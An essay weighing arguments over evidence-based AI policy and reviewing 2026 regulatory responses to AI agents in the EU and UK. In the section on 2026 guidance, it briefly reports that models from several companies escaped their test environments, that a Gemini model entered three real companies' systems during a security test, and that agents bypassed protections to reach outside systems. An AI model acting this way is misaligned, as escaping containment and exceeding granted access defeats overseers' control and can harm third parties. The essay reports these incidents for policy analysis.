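People who disagree about much else have called for "evidence-based AI policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several of these calls before arguing against the way people use the phrase. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. The investor Martin Casado wants no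 new rules until people understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. Much AI research also depends on money from firms that regulation would affect. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by asking for more research.

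The tobacco comparison shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong in this case. By the mid-1960s researchers had studied large numbers of real smokers, whereas most of the evidence on populations of AI agents comes from games and a few incidents.

Casper and colleagues make a more useful argument when they distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers do it, as nutrition labeling requirements do for food. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments, monitoring and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They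 list 15 goals for process regulation and argue that governments can pursue them now.

One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers. They object that its proposals are vague and that it didn't disclose some authors' ties to industry. Yet the passage they quote recommends a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal", which is close to their own position on substantive rules. Both positions fit the arithmetic of thresholds, in which a burdensome commitment needs a higher probability to justify it than a light or reversible one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favours policies that generate evidence. It counts systematic analysis as evidence even without randomised trials, because the science of testing AI is still immature. A careful game would qualify under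 that definition, but its weight would still depend on its design.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the downsides of process rules. Casper and colleagues consider the downside of registering a few systems unnecessarily "practically negligible". That seems right for a form that a large developer fills in once, but less obvious for a rule that ties every agent to a named person. Chan and colleagues warn that such links could expose whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. To the fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones, Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the new information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is a good answer as long as officials read the information carefully, but the risk reports' treatment of GovSim suggests that they may not always get a careful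 summary.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calibrate a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe. But a regulator who declines to estimate a probability must still decide whether to act, and either choice implies a view about whether the probability exceeds the threshold for acting. It may be easier to start from the threshold. An official who can't say whether the chance of a loss is 5% or 40% can still see that a measure with a threshold of 1% is worth taking and one with a threshold of 91% is not. For thresholds between those extremes, the lack of calibration is an obstacle that more rounds of the same game won't remove.

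Casado's point about marginal risk matters only for some measures. A queue protects a server whether the excess requests come from AI agents, people or ordinary scripts, so the airline needs to know only the total risk. A rule that applies to AI agents alone can prevent only the overloads that agents would cause. To judge such a rule, a regulator needs to compare the agents' traffic with the traffic it replaces, and most games don't include that comparison.

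### Guidance on agents in 2026

Incidents drove the debate over rules for agents in the second half of 2026 more than games did. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Union considers its existing powers sufficient and that legal experts question how far those powers reach. Their reach became a more pressing question after models from several companies got out of their test environments. In one case, a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test.

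British regulators have mostly started from existing law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. Their joint statement from October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how current rules apply to personal AI agents. In November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. Explaining how an existing duty applies to agents takes less evidence than creating a new one, because legislators have already accepted the case for the duty.

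The data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office, has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems, according to *AI agents*, a consultant's article (Neely, 2026). It also opened a six-week call for evidence, which will shape guidance and a statutory code. Neely stresses that these are enquiries and that the regulator has not found anyone in breach. Asking for evidence before writing the code is an easy way to learn, but six weeks is too short to design and run a field trial of a remedy.

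A regulator that isn't ready to impose a costly rule can announce in advance what would trigger it. For example, it might say that every booking agent must use a separate random number if airlines report more than five agent-caused outages in a year. People who disagree about the probability of outages can still agree on the trigger, and firms have time to prepare. The regulator must first require airlines to report their outages and record which ones agents caused.

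A trigger of this kind suits frequent, survivable failures, but it would be a poor safeguard against a disaster that gives no warning. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine flights without an accident are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A rule triggered by the first explosion would have come too late to protect the crew.
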